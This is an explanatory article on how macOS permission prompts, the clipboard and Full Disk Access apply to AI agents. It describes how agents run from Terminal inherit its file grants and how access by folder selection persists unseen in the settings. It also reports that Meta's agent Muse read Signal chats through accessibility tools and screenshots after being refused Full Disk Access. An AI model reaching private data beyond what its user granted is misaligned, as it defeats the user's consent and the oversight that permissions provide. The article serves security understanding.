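# Operating-system permission prompts as a safeguard against AI agents reading private data

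## How an operating system decides whether an app may read private data

A permission prompt is a dialog in which the operating system asks the user whether an app may access something, such as the microphone, the photo library or the Documents folder. The app has to wait for the answer. Phones and computers have worked this way for more than a decade. For most of that time, an app had one recognisable job, so a person asked about the camera could usually connect the request with the app's purpose.

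AI agents strain that arrangement. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps on a user's behalf, often across several apps. An agent that prepares someone for a meeting may need access to the calendar, the mail, a folder of notes and whatever is on the screen. How well a permission prompt protects the user depends on what the operating system does before showing it and what it does with the user's answer. macOS, Apple's operating system for the Mac, is a good example, mostly because outside developers have spent years reading its logs.

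### Why the system asks at all

Desktop operating systems inherited a design in which the file system records which users may read or change each file. A program runs with the rights of the user who started it, so these rules protect a user's files from other users but not from the programs that user runs. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?*, Mac developer and writer Howard Oakley gives the example of a mail client, which must be able to read the user's mail. A note-taking app or photo editor running in the same account can then read that mail too.

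*I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* (Alpert, 2025) applies this to agents. Alpert pointed out that separate user accounts would create a real boundary, but in practice people do all their work in one account. Microsoft has since tried giving agents their own accounts on Windows. Alpert also saw no good way to give an agent access to everything on a computer except the password manager, the bank and the file that holds her cloud service keys.

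One remedy is sandboxing, which runs a program inside limits that the operating system enforces. On the Mac, a sandboxed app can reach only the files that its entitlements allow. Entitlements are capabilities recorded in the app's signature, and the user cannot alter them, as Oakley explains in The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC*. Apple requires a sandbox for apps in its App Store, but plenty of Mac software comes from elsewhere and runs without one. Fixed limits also suit a game better than a backup program or a search tool, whose developer cannot list in advance which files it will need.

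So platform vendors, the companies that make operating systems and set the rules for apps, added another layer of protection. They listed sensitive resources, which are data and devices that the system guards separately, whatever the ordinary file permissions allow. On macOS the list includes the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage, removable and network drives, calendars, contacts, photos, the camera, the microphone, the contents of the screen, and the ability to control other apps. Users can't add folders to the list or remove them. Alpert's file of cloud keys is in a hidden folder outside Desktop, Documents and Downloads, and Oakley's list of protected locations doesn't cover it.

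The same access can be welcome or unwelcome depending on the user and the purpose, so a vendor that settled every request by rule, without asking the user, would get some wrong. A video-calling app needs the camera, but a photo editor might need it too, if the owner likes to take pictures from inside the editor. macOS records which program made the request and which resource it requested, but not why. Oakley thinks the user should therefore decide, even when the question looks pointless, because an unexpected app occasionally requests the camera. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* similarly describes the goal as full transparency, consent and control over what apps do with people's data.

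Some Mac users reject permission prompts altogether. In a comment on *Terminal and Full Disk Access* (2022), a post by the Mac developer Michael Tsai, one reader argued that a dialog doesn't give people enough information to judge whether an app is trustworthy, so they either grant trust blindly or lose features. This seems right, because users know what the access is for but usually know very little about how the app will actually use the data. However, Apple engineers Jacobson and Yancey (2019), in the developer talk *Advances in macOS Security*, presented the prompt as only one layer of protection among several. Other checks try to keep malicious software from running, and the prompts limit what it can reach if it runs anyway.

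### One request, step by step

Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) is the part of macOS that checks, prompts for and records access to private data. It first became visible to users as a Privacy tab in the system preferences of Mac OS X 10.8. Apple greatly widened its reach in macOS 10.14 (2018) and 10.15 (2019).

Suppose a newly installed app tries to list the files in the user's Documents folder, and the user has done nothing to point it there. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), a series in which Oakley traced such requests through the logs of macOS 26.4, gives most of the sequence:

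1. The app makes an ordinary file request. macOS applies a system-wide sandbox policy to every process, including apps that have no sandbox of their own, and this policy intercepts the request. Mark Rowe's *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) supplies the detail: some rules in the policy carry a condition that demands the user's approval, and for those the kernel (the core of the operating system) hands the request to a background service, which queries TCC.
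2. TCC works out which app is responsible. For an app that the user opened from the Dock, the answer is the app itself. For a helper or a typed command, TCC follows the chain of programs that launched it until it arrives at an app with a window. It also checks the program's signature.
3. TCC looks for Full Disk Access, a permission that opens nearly all of a user's files. An app that has it gets the folder at once.
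4. Failing that, TCC looks for an answer about this particular folder. The Eclectic Light Company lists three cases. If the user has allowed access before, the request goes through. If the user has switched access off in the settings, TCC refuses without asking. If there is no answer on record, TCC displays a prompt.
5. The prompt names the responsible app and the folder, and it can include a sentence in which the developer explains the reason. Meanwhile the app's request hangs. In one log that Oakley published in The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can't trust Privacy & Security* (2026), about 2.6 seconds passed between the request for approval and the grant, and nearly all of that would have been a person reading and clicking.
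6. TCC stores the answer in a database and applies it to later requests from the same app for the same folder.

Under this rule, commonly called "ask on first use", the system asks about each app once per resource, and the answer holds until somebody changes it. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders*, Oakley gives the example of Viable, his own program for running virtual machines. It prompts for Downloads and Desktop the first time it needs them and never again, and if he deletes the program, its entries stay in the settings until he removes them. The rule limits the number of prompts, which matters because people attend less to a warning the more often they see it. But an answer given for one task also covers every later task.

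The details vary with the resource. For the camera, Apple's code libraries query TCC, and the sandbox policy is meant to catch programs that bypass the libraries and access the hardware directly. An app's first attempt to record the screen fails, and a dialog sends the user to the settings to approve the app. Screen recording is also an exception to the rule that a user's answer lasts. Since macOS 15, the system has periodically reminded people that they allowed it, which has drawn many complaints.

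Saving is less restricted than reading. An app can create a new file in Documents without a prompt, because the aim is to protect what the folder already contains. On removable and network drives, however, both saving and opening files require consent, and consent for either action covers both, according to The Eclectic Light Company.

### When the user's own action counts as permission

People often open files from protected folders without seeing a prompt, because macOS treats certain actions as permission. Choosing a file in an Open dialog, double-clicking it or dragging it onto an app shows which file the user wants that app to have, so a prompt would be redundant. Apple calls this inferred permission user intent. The other kind, user consent, is permission that a person gives by answering a prompt or changing a setting.

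Jacobson and Yancey explained to developers how consent differs from intent. A consent prompt appears after an app has tried to read something, and it interrupts the user. To limit these interruptions, Apple made each consent cover a whole class of data, such as every file on the Desktop. With intent, the user selects the data before the app tries to read it, so there is no interruption, and the app gets access only to what the user selected.

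If an app could draw its own Open dialog and press the button, the choice of file would not show the user's intent. Since macOS 10.15, the dialog has therefore run in a process separate from the app. The app cannot press OK by calling a function, and it gets the chosen file only after the user has finished. The one narrow extension is for companion files. For example, when a user picks a film in a video player, the player may also open the subtitle file with the same name in the same folder, if the developer has declared that file type.

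Oakley's standard counter-example is a search tool, which has to look inside every file in Documents. No one is going to show intent by selecting those files one at a time, so the system prompts the user to allow access to the whole folder.

An AI agent usually resembles the search tool, because much of its appeal is that it finds relevant material without being handed it. The more it does this, the more it depends on broad consent. The user's intent is enough to justify access in simpler cases, such as when a person drags one contract into an assistant and asks for a summary.

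Jacobson and Yancey noted that consent dialogs and the inference of intent both rely on real input from the user, so macOS discards simulated clicks and keystrokes unless the user has approved the app for Accessibility, a permission originally meant for software that helps disabled people control the computer. An agent that operates other apps by mouse and keyboard needs this permission or a similar one. Alpert likewise observed that to let an AI act on a computer, people have to turn on most of the things the system was protecting. After that, a click in an Open dialog may come from the agent, so it is much weaker evidence of what the person wanted.

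### Whose permission an agent uses

Many coding agents have no window. A developer starts Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, for example, by typing its name in Terminal, the Mac app for running commands. TCC has to attribute the agent's requests to some app, and for most commands run this way, that app is Terminal.

Oakley demonstrated this in The Eclectic Light Company's *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain* (2018). He typed a command in Terminal to list the folder that holds his calendars. TCC traced the command back to Terminal and displayed a prompt asking whether Terminal could access his calendars. The prompt gave no reason for the request. TCC would have denied a third-party app that supplied no reason, but it exempts Terminal from that requirement. Oakley refused, and the command failed. He then gave Terminal Full Disk Access, reopened it and typed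 the same command. TCC traced it to Terminal again and allowed it without a prompt because Terminal now had permission.

*The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, an article from the software company Qt, shows the effect with a small program that only opens the calendar folder. macOS showed a prompt in the program's own name when it was started from the Finder, but in iTerm's name when it was started from iTerm, an alternative to Terminal. TCC stores the user's answer under the responsible app, and that app's child processes inherit it.

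TCC treats a coding agent run from Terminal the same way as the calendar command. Suppose a developer gave Terminal Full Disk Access last year so that a backup script would run. Today she starts an agent there and asks it to find an old invoice. When the agent lists her Documents folder, TCC attributes the request to Terminal, finds last year's grant and allows it. She sees no prompt, and the list of apps with Full Disk Access includes Terminal but not the agent. If Terminal had no permissions, she would see a prompt, but it would name Terminal, and her approval would also cover anything run there afterwards, including programs the agent installs or writes for itself.

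The agent may well ask her before it acts. Claude Code and Codex both have approval settings, and Alpert admitted that she usually approves the commands they ask about. But those prompts come from the agent's software, not from macOS. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can touch, which the operating system should enforce even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing, and when the agent must ask, which the tool's own rules decide. In the invoice example, macOS already allows the access, so the tool's rules are the only remaining safeguard.

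Nobody seems to have counted how many people give Terminal Full Disk Access. The developer Jeff Johnson, whom Tsai quotes, wrote that many expert users do so because the prompts become so annoying there. He added that any app without a sandbox can open a script in Terminal, so the grant in effect extends to all of those apps too. A commenter correctly replied that Terminal has no such access until somebody deliberately turns it on. Tsai's answer is more relevant to agents. He said that people also turn it on while troubleshooting, that the elevation is not temporary, and that he guesses it often stays on. Apple now steers people towards narrower grants. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, and Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, report that test versions of macOS 27.3 let users approve particular folders. Permissions that users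 gave earlier stay in force, including any old grant to Terminal.

Makers of agents have adapted to the rule. The documentation for OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer, warns that macOS may block terminal and background processes from accessing the three personal folders. If file requests hang, the documentation advises users to grant access to the program the agent is running under.

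This weakens the idea of consenting to a named app. The prompt names the app on the assumption that the user can judge whether it should have her documents. She may recognise Terminal as an Apple app, but it has no purpose of its own for her to judge. Her approval covers an open-ended set of programs launched from Terminal, some of which did not exist when she gave it. The inheritance rule made sense for the case Qt describes as natural, in which an app launches its own small helpers. The rule treats a coding agent the same way, although an agent is much more independent than a helper.

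TCC can technically check the agent's permissions under the agent's own name instead. Qt found that a launching program can set a flag that disclaims responsibility for a process it starts, which makes the new process responsible for its own permissions. Qt adopted this for its programming tool, Qt Creator, which had been accumulating permission descriptions for contacts and photos that only its customers' programs needed. Something similar happens in Apple's programming tool, Xcode. In the developer forum thread *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, a user found two entries in the TCC database for the Claude agent inside Xcode, separate from Xcode itself. The system had filed them under the agent's location on disk, which the standard reset command rejected as an invalid app identifier, so the user could not easily clear them.

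The operating system also attributes actions to programs, not to the scripts they run. Scripts are run by a general-purpose program called an interpreter, and an Apple engineer whom Tsai quotes explained that macOS cannot distinguish a script's actions from its interpreter's. Giving the interpreter permission would therefore give permission to every script it runs. He suggested packaging each script as a standalone program. That works for a script somebody uses every week, but it is hard to see how it would work for an agent that writes a new one every few minutes.

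### What macOS 27 changed

Apple has repeatedly patched flaws that researchers found in TCC, including the one described in *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?*, which it fixed in macOS 15.5. macOS 27, which The Eclectic Light Company's *Golden Gate* dates to 14 September 2026, went further by changing how TCC itself works.

Apple has moved each user's database of answers to permission prompts from that user's Library folder into a protected system container. In the old location, an attacker whose program had Full Disk Access could modify the file and so change the privacy settings without triggering a prompt. A developer whom Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* called the change a great move for that reason. According to a comment on the same post, the file is still writable on a Mac whose owner has switched off System Integrity Protection, which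 protects system files even from administrators.

The move caused problems for legitimate software. Makers of backup programs tested for Full Disk Access by trying to read the old database file, and on macOS 27 that test fails even when the user has granted the permission. In the forum thread *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27*, the Apple engineer Kevin Elliott confirmed that no supported test exists and suggested checking whether a few important locations open. In another thread, *User TCC DB inaccessible for CI setups*, a developer could no longer load ready-made permissions onto the virtual machines that test his company's apps.

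The other change affects containers, the folders where sandboxed macOS apps keep their data. Starting with macOS 15, an app that tried to read another developer's container triggered a prompt. macOS 27 refuses by default and displays nothing, and a user who wants to allow the access has to find the entry in the Privacy & Security settings, according to the release notes that Tsai quotes in *macOS 27 Golden Gate Announced* (2026). Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains what this means for developers. The restriction is based on the developer's identity, so two apps from one company can still share data, and an app can still read a file that the user selects in an Open dialog.

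Refusing access without a prompt is a clear gain for security, since a user cannot click through a prompt that never appears. Crosley complains that the refusal is silent. The path to the container looks valid, and access is refused only later, when the error can be mistaken for a missing file. An agent could easily tell its user that the notes she asked for do not exist.

The system also protects only some apps' data. The developer in Tsai's post noticed that Terminal could no longer open the folder where the Firefox browser keeps its profile, even though Firefox is not a sandboxed app. Data from MacPass, a password manager, was stored right next to it and was still accessible. He traced the difference to the system's built-in list of chosen apps.

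### Access that the settings do not show

TCC is supposed to let people withdraw access in the settings after granting it. In April 2026, Oakley's article *Why you can't trust Privacy & Security* showed that this can fail. Oakley used a small test app, Insent, that can reach the Documents folder either by consent, when the user allows it at a prompt, or by intent, when the user selects the folder in an Open dialog. He allowed access at the prompt, then switched it off in the settings, and Insent could no longer read Documents. Next he selected the Documents folder in Insent's Open dialog. After that, Insent could read files in Documents without the dialog, even though the settings still showed its access as disabled.

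Oakley later explained in The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) series that the two kinds of permission are stored in different places. The system records consent in the TCC database, which the settings display. It records intent as a small label on the folder itself, and the kernel's sandbox checks that label first. If the label permits the app, the request never reaches TCC, and neither the log nor the settings show any trace of it. Oakley considers this a feature of access by intent, not a bug. He suspects that Apple is reluctant to document it because an app that could forge such labels would bypass TCC altogether.

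Undoing the access required a typed command to reset the app's permissions and then a restart. He later said the restart may be the step that matters, because it invalidates the tokens behind the labels, but he was not certain, and some of his tests gave inconsistent results. Each label covers only one folder, and an app can get that label only if the user selects the folder in the dialog, which would make a deliberate attack rather conspicuous. He ran the tests on macOS 26.4 and expected similar results from version 13.5 onwards.

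An ordinary user of an agent could still end up in this situation by accident. Agents that work on a project commonly begin by having the user choose a folder. Someone who chose Documents once, changed their mind a month later and switched the agent off under Files & Folders would reasonably believe that it could no longer read that folder. Jacobson and Yancey described intent as the narrow kind of permission, limited to the files a person is dealing with. But when the user selects a whole folder, this permission can be broader and last longer than the consent it replaced.

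The Eclectic Light Company found no switch in the settings for iCloud Drive or other cloud storage. Tsai (2026), in *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, had assumed that access by intent ended when the app quit. His own Mac mostly has the opposite problem, in that TCC keeps losing the permission he has given certain apps to access his Documents folder and prompts him again.

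## The clipboard: from silent reading to permission

macOS can guard the Documents folder because private files stay there and most apps have no reason to look inside. The clipboard is harder to guard, because its purpose is to carry data from one app to another. Apple's *NSPasteboard*, a reference page for Mac developers, describes a single pasteboard server that all running apps share. ("Pasteboard" is Apple's internal name for the clipboard.) When someone copies a password from a password manager, the browser can read it, and so can everything else that is running.

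The clipboard's contents also keep changing. Someone who lets an app read her calendar knows roughly what she is sharing, but her clipboard might hold a shopping list at noon and a bank account number a minute later. It usually keeps the last item until she copies something else. Clipboard access can even bypass other permissions. iPhone photos normally record where the owner took them, so an app that she has refused her location could get it from a photo she copied, as Sophos' *Apple’s iOS pasteboard leaks location data to spy apps* explains. By default, text copied on an iPhone also reaches the clipboard of a nearby Mac, as heise's *More warning dialogs ahead* points out.

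An app that pastes at the user's request makes much the same call to the system as an app that reads the clipboard without being asked. Tsai's *Pasteboard Privacy Preview in macOS 15.4* (2025) quotes Miguel Arroz, a former Apple employee who asked the company for some protection years ago. He had noticed that Facebook's iPhone app read the clipboard whenever he switched to it and offered to post any web address it found. But he thought a good control would be incredibly hard to build, because an operating system has no straightforward way to determine whether a paste is legitimate.

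### What Mysk and Haj Bakry measured

In early 2020, iPhone apps could read the clipboard without asking permission or showing the user any sign of it. The phone's system log recorded each read, and any developer could view the log by connecting the phone to Xcode. The researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk used the log to monitor apps from the App Store's top lists. They published the results that March in Mysk's *Popular iPhone and iPad Apps Snooping on the Pasteboard* (2020).

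They opened each app and searched the log for entries about the pasteboard. One kind of entry recorded that the app had loaded the contents and what type of data they were. They listed an app only if it read the clipboard every time they opened it. They left out many apps that read it once at launch and not again until someone quit and restarted them.

The list still ran to more than fifty apps. It included seventeen news apps, among them those of the New York Times, Fox News and Reuters, and nineteen games, along with TikTok, Viber, AliExpress and The Weather Network. All of them read copied text but not copied pictures or documents. Some had no feature that used text, so convenience is a poor explanation for why they read it.

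The log could show that an app had received the text but not what it did next, and Mysk and Haj Bakry said they didn't know. A reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog guessed that many of the apps had included the same advertising or analytics code from another company. The list doesn't show how common the practice was, because the researchers picked the apps for variety. They probably also missed some apps that read the clipboard, since an app can wait to read it until, for example, the user signs up.

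### How iOS went from telling to asking

Apple's first response, in iOS 14, was a banner that appeared whenever an app read text copied elsewhere. Developers got a test version in June 2020. Schneier (2020), in *iPhone Apps Stealing Clipboard Data*, wrote that testers soon realized how many apps did this and how often. One video of the banners drew more than 87,000 views in under a week, and LinkedIn and Reddit were soon found to be reading the clipboard too. According to Sophos' *iOS 14 flags TikTok, 53 other apps spying on iPhone clipboards*, TikTok had promised months earlier to stop, but the banner showed that it was still doing so.

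The banner appears after the app already has the text, so it can't protect a password, but it did make silently reading the clipboard embarrassing. When Mysk and Haj Bakry retested the apps that June and August, many had stopped. The New York Times, Fox News and AliExpress were among those first found to have stopped in August. It's hard to separate the banner's effect from that of the press coverage, though much of the coverage was about the banner.

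According to MacRumors' *Apple to Block Mac Apps From Secretly Accessing Your Clipboard*, Apple added a secure paste option in iOS 15 that prevents an app from seeing text copied in another app until the user pastes it.

iOS 16, released in September 2022, began asking first. If an app tries to read text from another app and the user has not chosen to paste, iOS holds up the read and displays a prompt. The start was rough. heise recalls a constant barrage of dialogs for practically every copy and paste, and Apple had to make several corrections. The first came within weeks, in an update that dealt with prompts appearing more often than they should. iOS 16.1 followed in October with a setting for each app, which lets the user choose between asking every time, always allowing and always refusing.

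iOS 16 also gave developers a paste button that avoids the prompt. The app leaves room for the button, but iOS draws it and handles the tap. The developer can adjust its colours and shape but cannot press it from code. When the user taps it, the app receives whatever is on the clipboard at that moment. This is user intent again, as with the Open dialog on the Mac, and it is narrower than an "always allow" setting because it covers one item. The ordinary Paste command in the iOS editing menu works without a prompt for the same reason.

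The button doesn't help an app that is designed to act before the user does, such as a browser that offers to open a link the user has just copied. Such an app has to trigger the prompt, possibly many times a day. In the Apple forum thread *Any way to remove the persistent "Allow Paste" pop up*, a developer wanted to stop the prompt from returning after a user had already agreed. Another developer knew of no way to do it in code, and an Apple engineer suggested filing a request.

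Until this year, every iOS app could also check how many times the clipboard had changed since the owner set up the phone, without reading what was on it. If two apps get the same high number at the same moment, they are very probably on the same phone, which helps companies recognise a person across apps. Apple fixed this in the third test version of iOS 27, according to Privacy Guides' *Apple Patches App Privacy Issue, Many More Left Unaddressed for Now* (2026).

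### The design Apple previewed for the Mac

For years the Mac had none of these controls. Jeff Nadeau, an Apple software engineer cited by MacRumors, said Apple had found Mac apps that continuously scraped the clipboard in the background. In April 2025, Apple told developers in its *AppKit updates* to prepare for a change, which they could try on macOS 15.4 by typing a command.

The main element was an alert with two buttons, Allow and Deny. It would appear when an app read the shared clipboard from code, unless the read resulted from the user's input on something that macOS classifies as paste-related, such as Paste in the Edit menu. An app that read the clipboard on starting up would therefore trigger the alert.

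To avoid needless alerts, Apple also added methods that let an app check what kind of data is on the clipboard without seeing the data or notifying the user. In heise's example, a mail program can check whether the user has copied an email address and ask to read it only if they have. This reveals a little about the clipboard, but much less than the text itself would. A related method returns the matching value, which Apple describes as reading the contents.

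Finally, an app could look up whether its reads were always allowed, never allowed or subject to an alert. Tsai thought this was better than Full Disk Access, where developers have to guess. The settings gained a "Paste from Other Apps" section offering Ask, Allow and Deny, though an app would appear there only after triggering its first alert.

For this to work, macOS has to know that a paste command came from the user. The developer Gui Rambo, whom Tsai quotes, found that turning on the preview moved an app's menus into a separate system process. Apple had already taken the same precaution with the Open dialog.

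Moving the menus caused bugs, and Rambo saw custom icons disappear from them. A developer of Default Folder X, a utility for Open and Save dialogs, wrote in a comment that sorting menu items became very slow and that he couldn't select any item with a submenu. He spent half an afternoon looking for the bug before he remembered the preview. Another commenter's app reads the clipboard when the user picks a command from its File or Dock menu. At first only the Dock command triggered the alert, but a few months later both did, even though the user had requested the read in both cases.

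### What has shipped in macOS 26 and 27

The press expected the alerts in autumn 2025 with the next major version, macOS 26. Mendes's *macOS 16 set for major clipboard privacy update* used the number people then assumed the release would have. But when macOS 26 arrived, the developer Felix Schwarz found no sign of the feature unless he turned it on himself. In March 2026, Rambo still called it a developer preview and suspected the trouble with menus was part of the reason. Apple's page, which has entries up to June 2026, still describes the feature as upcoming.

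macOS 27 seems to have gone backwards. A reader of Tsai's blog reported that, according to the release notes for the second test version of macOS 27.2, the preview command no longer does anything. Someone else asked whether that meant Apple had given up or had switched the alerts on for everyone. The only answer came from a user who had seen no alerts and no clipboard settings, but who had also turned off two of the Mac's security features. Apple released macOS 27.2 on 26 October, the date of Mendes (2026), in *macOS 27.2 Golden Gate now available, here’s everything new*. On this evidence Apple has withdrawn the preview without putting anything in its place, and a Mac app can still read the clipboard silently.

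An AI agent can also read the clipboard. macOS includes a command, pbpaste, that prints the clipboard's text, and a coding agent that runs commands in Terminal can use it like any other.

Apple has shipped two other clipboard features in the meantime. macOS 26 added a clipboard history to Spotlight, the system's search tool, and Rambo noted that it doesn't ask for permission. macOS 26.4 added a warning in Terminal for people whom a scammer has persuaded to paste a harmful command. An analysis that Tsai quotes found that Terminal checks which app the text came from against a list of 74 apps, rather than checking the text itself, so even "hello world" can set off the warning.

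The Terminal warning protects against harmful text coming in, not private text going out, but it shows that macOS can identify which app supplied the clipboard's contents. One of Tsai's readers had suggested using that information to control when apps can read the clipboard. He argued that a file path copied from the Finder is rarely secret, but that a disk-cleaning tool running in the background, for example, should not be able to read anything copied from a password manager. Prompts that took the source app into account seem better than prompts based only on the name of the app reading the clipboard, because they would interrupt people mainly when they had copied something sensitive.

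### Android, browsers and Windows

Android mostly blocks clipboard reads or tells the user about them. Since Android 10 (2019), only the app in use and the user's chosen keyboard can read the clipboard. Since Android 12 (2021), the system has shown a short message when an app reads something the user copied in a different app. Android 13 (2022) clears the clipboard after a while and lets password managers mark an item as sensitive to hide it in the on-screen preview.

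None of this stops the foreground app from reading a password the user copied a minute earlier. It does block background reads without asking her anything, which iOS-style prompts cannot do. But it also means that a Mac-style clipboard manager can hardly exist on Android unless it is also the keyboard.

Because any website might be hostile, browsers require a secure connection and the user's agreement before a page's own code can read the clipboard. When the user presses the paste shortcut, the page receives the contents, as an app would. For other reads, Chrome displays a permission prompt and remembers the answer for that site. Safari and Firefox instead show a small Paste button that the user must click each time. Like Apple's paste button, this has the advantage that agreeing once does not give permanent access to the clipboard.

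Windows has long done none of the three for ordinary desktop programs. Any of them can read the clipboard, and Windows will notify a program each time the contents change. Windows keeps a clipboard history only if the user turns it on, and an app that copies something secret can ask Windows to leave it out. These controls limit only what Windows stores, so other programs can still read whatever is on the clipboard.

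### Programs that have to read everything

A clipboard manager keeps a history of what the user has copied, so that she can paste something from an hour ago. To do this it has to read every new item, usually while she is working in another app. One of Tsai's readers uses a clipboard history a couple of dozen times a day and has a script that detects copied YouTube links and saves the videos. An assistant that offered help with whatever its user copied would need the same access.

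On the Mac, apps have been able to read the clipboard without asking permission. In Bayram's *Sandbox Permissions for Clipboard Monitoring and Modification in a macOS App*, a developer asked on Apple's forum what a sandboxed app needs to read the clipboard continuously. Another developer replied that it needs no entitlement. An Apple support engineer called the plan "eminently achievable" but warned that the privacy controls from iOS could well come to the Mac.

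When Cesare Forelli turned on the 2025 preview, his app ClipBar, which shows the clipboard's current contents in the menu bar, triggered an alert every time the clipboard changed. Clicking Allow did not stop the alerts, because in an alert it means "allow this once", although in the settings it means "allow always". For an app like this, the alerts are useless as a safeguard, because users would have to approve the same harmless read all day and would eventually stop checking what they were approving.

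Jeff Johnson objected on behalf of simpler apps. His Link Unshortener used to fill in a web address from the clipboard when it opened. With the preview on, new customers would first see an alert that offered no way to allow pasting permanently and gave no reason for the request. Johnson removed the feature, which he described as making his app a little worse to avoid a much worse prompt. One reader replied that people can simply press Command-V, which is a fair point about a minor convenience. The missing explanation is harder to defend, because Apple lets developers state a reason when they ask for the microphone or the user's location.

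Apple responded to the request for an "always allow" button by telling a developer that it had deliberately left the option out of the alert, because an app could otherwise show alert after alert until a tired user granted permanent access. Apple wanted the app to direct people to the settings instead, so that they would realise they were making a lasting change to their privacy. Tsai called this "Security through obscurity."

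Apple's worry is reasonable. An app controls how often it reads the clipboard, and therefore how often the alert appears, which a dishonest developer could exploit. But the extra step protects people only if it makes them think. Forelli added a screen to ClipBar that explains the problem, with one button that opens the right settings page and another that quits the app. Apple's reviewers approved it within days. Most people who want ClipBar will press the first button and flip the switch, and they probably won't weigh the decision any more carefully than they would have in the alert.

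Once users grant an app this permission, it can read every password and private message they copy from then on. The remaining protection is a label that developers can choose to respect. An app can label an item as concealed, and a well-behaved clipboard history will skip it, as Matthias, in *Yoink's Clipboard History and Your Privacy*, says his own app does.

Clipboard managers on the Mac can collect everything their user copies without asking, but they usually paste an old item into a document by simulating the Command-V keystroke, which requires the Accessibility permission. In a comment reproduced in *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026), the developer of Maccy, an open-source clipboard manager, says he needs the permission only for pasting and has struggled for eight years to explain it to users. In *Clipboard manager rejected under Guideline 2.4.5 for using CGEvent.post*,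 a developer reports that Apple's App Store reviewers twice rejected his app for using an accessibility feature for a purpose other than accessibility. A system meant to protect the clipboard would surely control reading more strictly than pasting.

Companies have a different reason to want continuous access. Many run data-loss-prevention software, which checks whether employees are moving confidential material where it should not go. Microsoft's version, for example, can stop people from pasting sensitive content into a browser on a Mac. Because this software monitors the person using the computer, she may have good reason to refuse permission, even though the computer's owner may be entitled to require it.

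*No MDM settings to control macOS pasteboard privacy?* (2025) describes a developer's test of such software on the macOS preview. The alert appeared almost immediately, when the program scanned the clipboard. For many other permissions, a company can approve an app in advance on all its Macs through device management, which lets administrators configure computers remotely. The developer found no such option for the clipboard in the fourth test version of macOS 26 and warned that a valuable function of the product would be "effectively crippled".

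Apple never switched the alerts on, so that did not happen. But in macOS 27 it stopped letting administrators silently grant the Accessibility permission, which many monitoring tools also need. The employee now sees a prompt with "Allow" already selected and may decline, according to the forum thread *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*. Microsoft (2026) warned customers that if users switch the permission off, its software will restrict Safari, Chrome and Firefox. An employee can therefore refuse the monitoring, but she may lose normal use of her browser.

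## Full Disk Access and Apple's new controls for AI agents

Most permission prompts on the Mac cover a single folder or kind of data, but two broader permissions override many of those limits. Full Disk Access lets an app read nearly all of the user's files, and a second permission lets it operate other apps. Backup programs and screen readers need this much access to work. AI agents now request it too. In autumn 2026, after a public dispute about what Meta's agent Muse had read, Apple began redesigning both permissions.

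### What Full Disk Access opens

Apple introduced Full Disk Access in 2018 so that programs such as backup and security software could skip the prompts for individual folders. A backup program has to copy everything, including folders that most apps should not read. If it had to ask about each protected folder, one refusal would leave a gap in the backup that the user might not discover until her disk failed. Security software also needs to read every folder, because malicious files can be anywhere.

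Full Disk Access lets an app read the user's mail, messages and browsing history, among other files. Until the test versions of macOS 27.3, an app that needed only one of these had to request access to all of them. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, gives the example of his own spam filter, SpamSieve, which needs the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history. He thinks this hurts both users, who expose more than they want to, and developers, because some users decide the app isn't worth the risk.

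Full Disk Access has spread far beyond backup software. All but one of Tsai's apps use it, often because the programming interface they should use is missing or broken. Heer has given it to apps including disk utilities, the drawing app Sketch and Terminal (*Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, 2026). The podcast episode *CCATP #844* (podfeet, 2026) describes SetShot, an app that shows which system settings a user has changed, written by Adam Engst of TidBITS, a publication about Apple. SetShot only has to read, but Engst must ask for Full Disk Access, which also allows writing.

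Full Disk Access has no prompt where a developer could explain why the app needs it. The app can only open the right settings page, where the user has to turn on the permission, so each developer writes their own instructions for getting there. Tsai thinks dishonest developers could exploit this. People are used to granting Full Disk Access to apps with no obvious need for it, and nearly all the text guiding them comes from the app.

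Many people may also misjudge the permission because of their phones. Gruber (2026) points out in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* that an iPhone user can agree to everything Muse asks for and it still can't read her email or iMessage conversations, because no permission for that exists. On a Mac, agreeing to everything exposes almost the whole startup disk. Gruber thinks non-technical users click OK because they assume Apple wouldn't let them allow anything truly dangerous. He has no survey evidence for this, but it fits what happened with Muse.

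AI agents have good reasons to ask for Full Disk Access. *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2* (Bergmann, 2026) describes how agents such as Muse search documents, mail, messages and photos, and edit files. Tsai adds that people install Muse because it can do more than Siri, Apple's own assistant, and that they probably want it to find things in their mail. But they had no way to allow that without giving it access to everything else.

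### Permission to control other apps

An agent can also get private data by operating the apps that display it. In macOS 27.2, one switch, called Device Control and Data Access, covers both assistive software and tools that automate work in other apps. Once the switch is on, an app can read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to Apple's description, which Hackett (2026) reproduces in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*.

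In the new version, an app with the unrestricted form of this permission can see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke, according to an Apple support document quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026).

An agent may still be able to read a user's conversations after she refuses it Full Disk Access. In November 2026, the news agency Reuters tested this with staff from the encrypted messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. According to a summary in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), *Meta’s New AI Assistant Unexpectedly Accessed Private Signal Chats*, Muse could read Signal chats on a Mac by using accessibility tools and taking screenshots. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between devices but can't hide text on the screen, so Muse did not have to break it.

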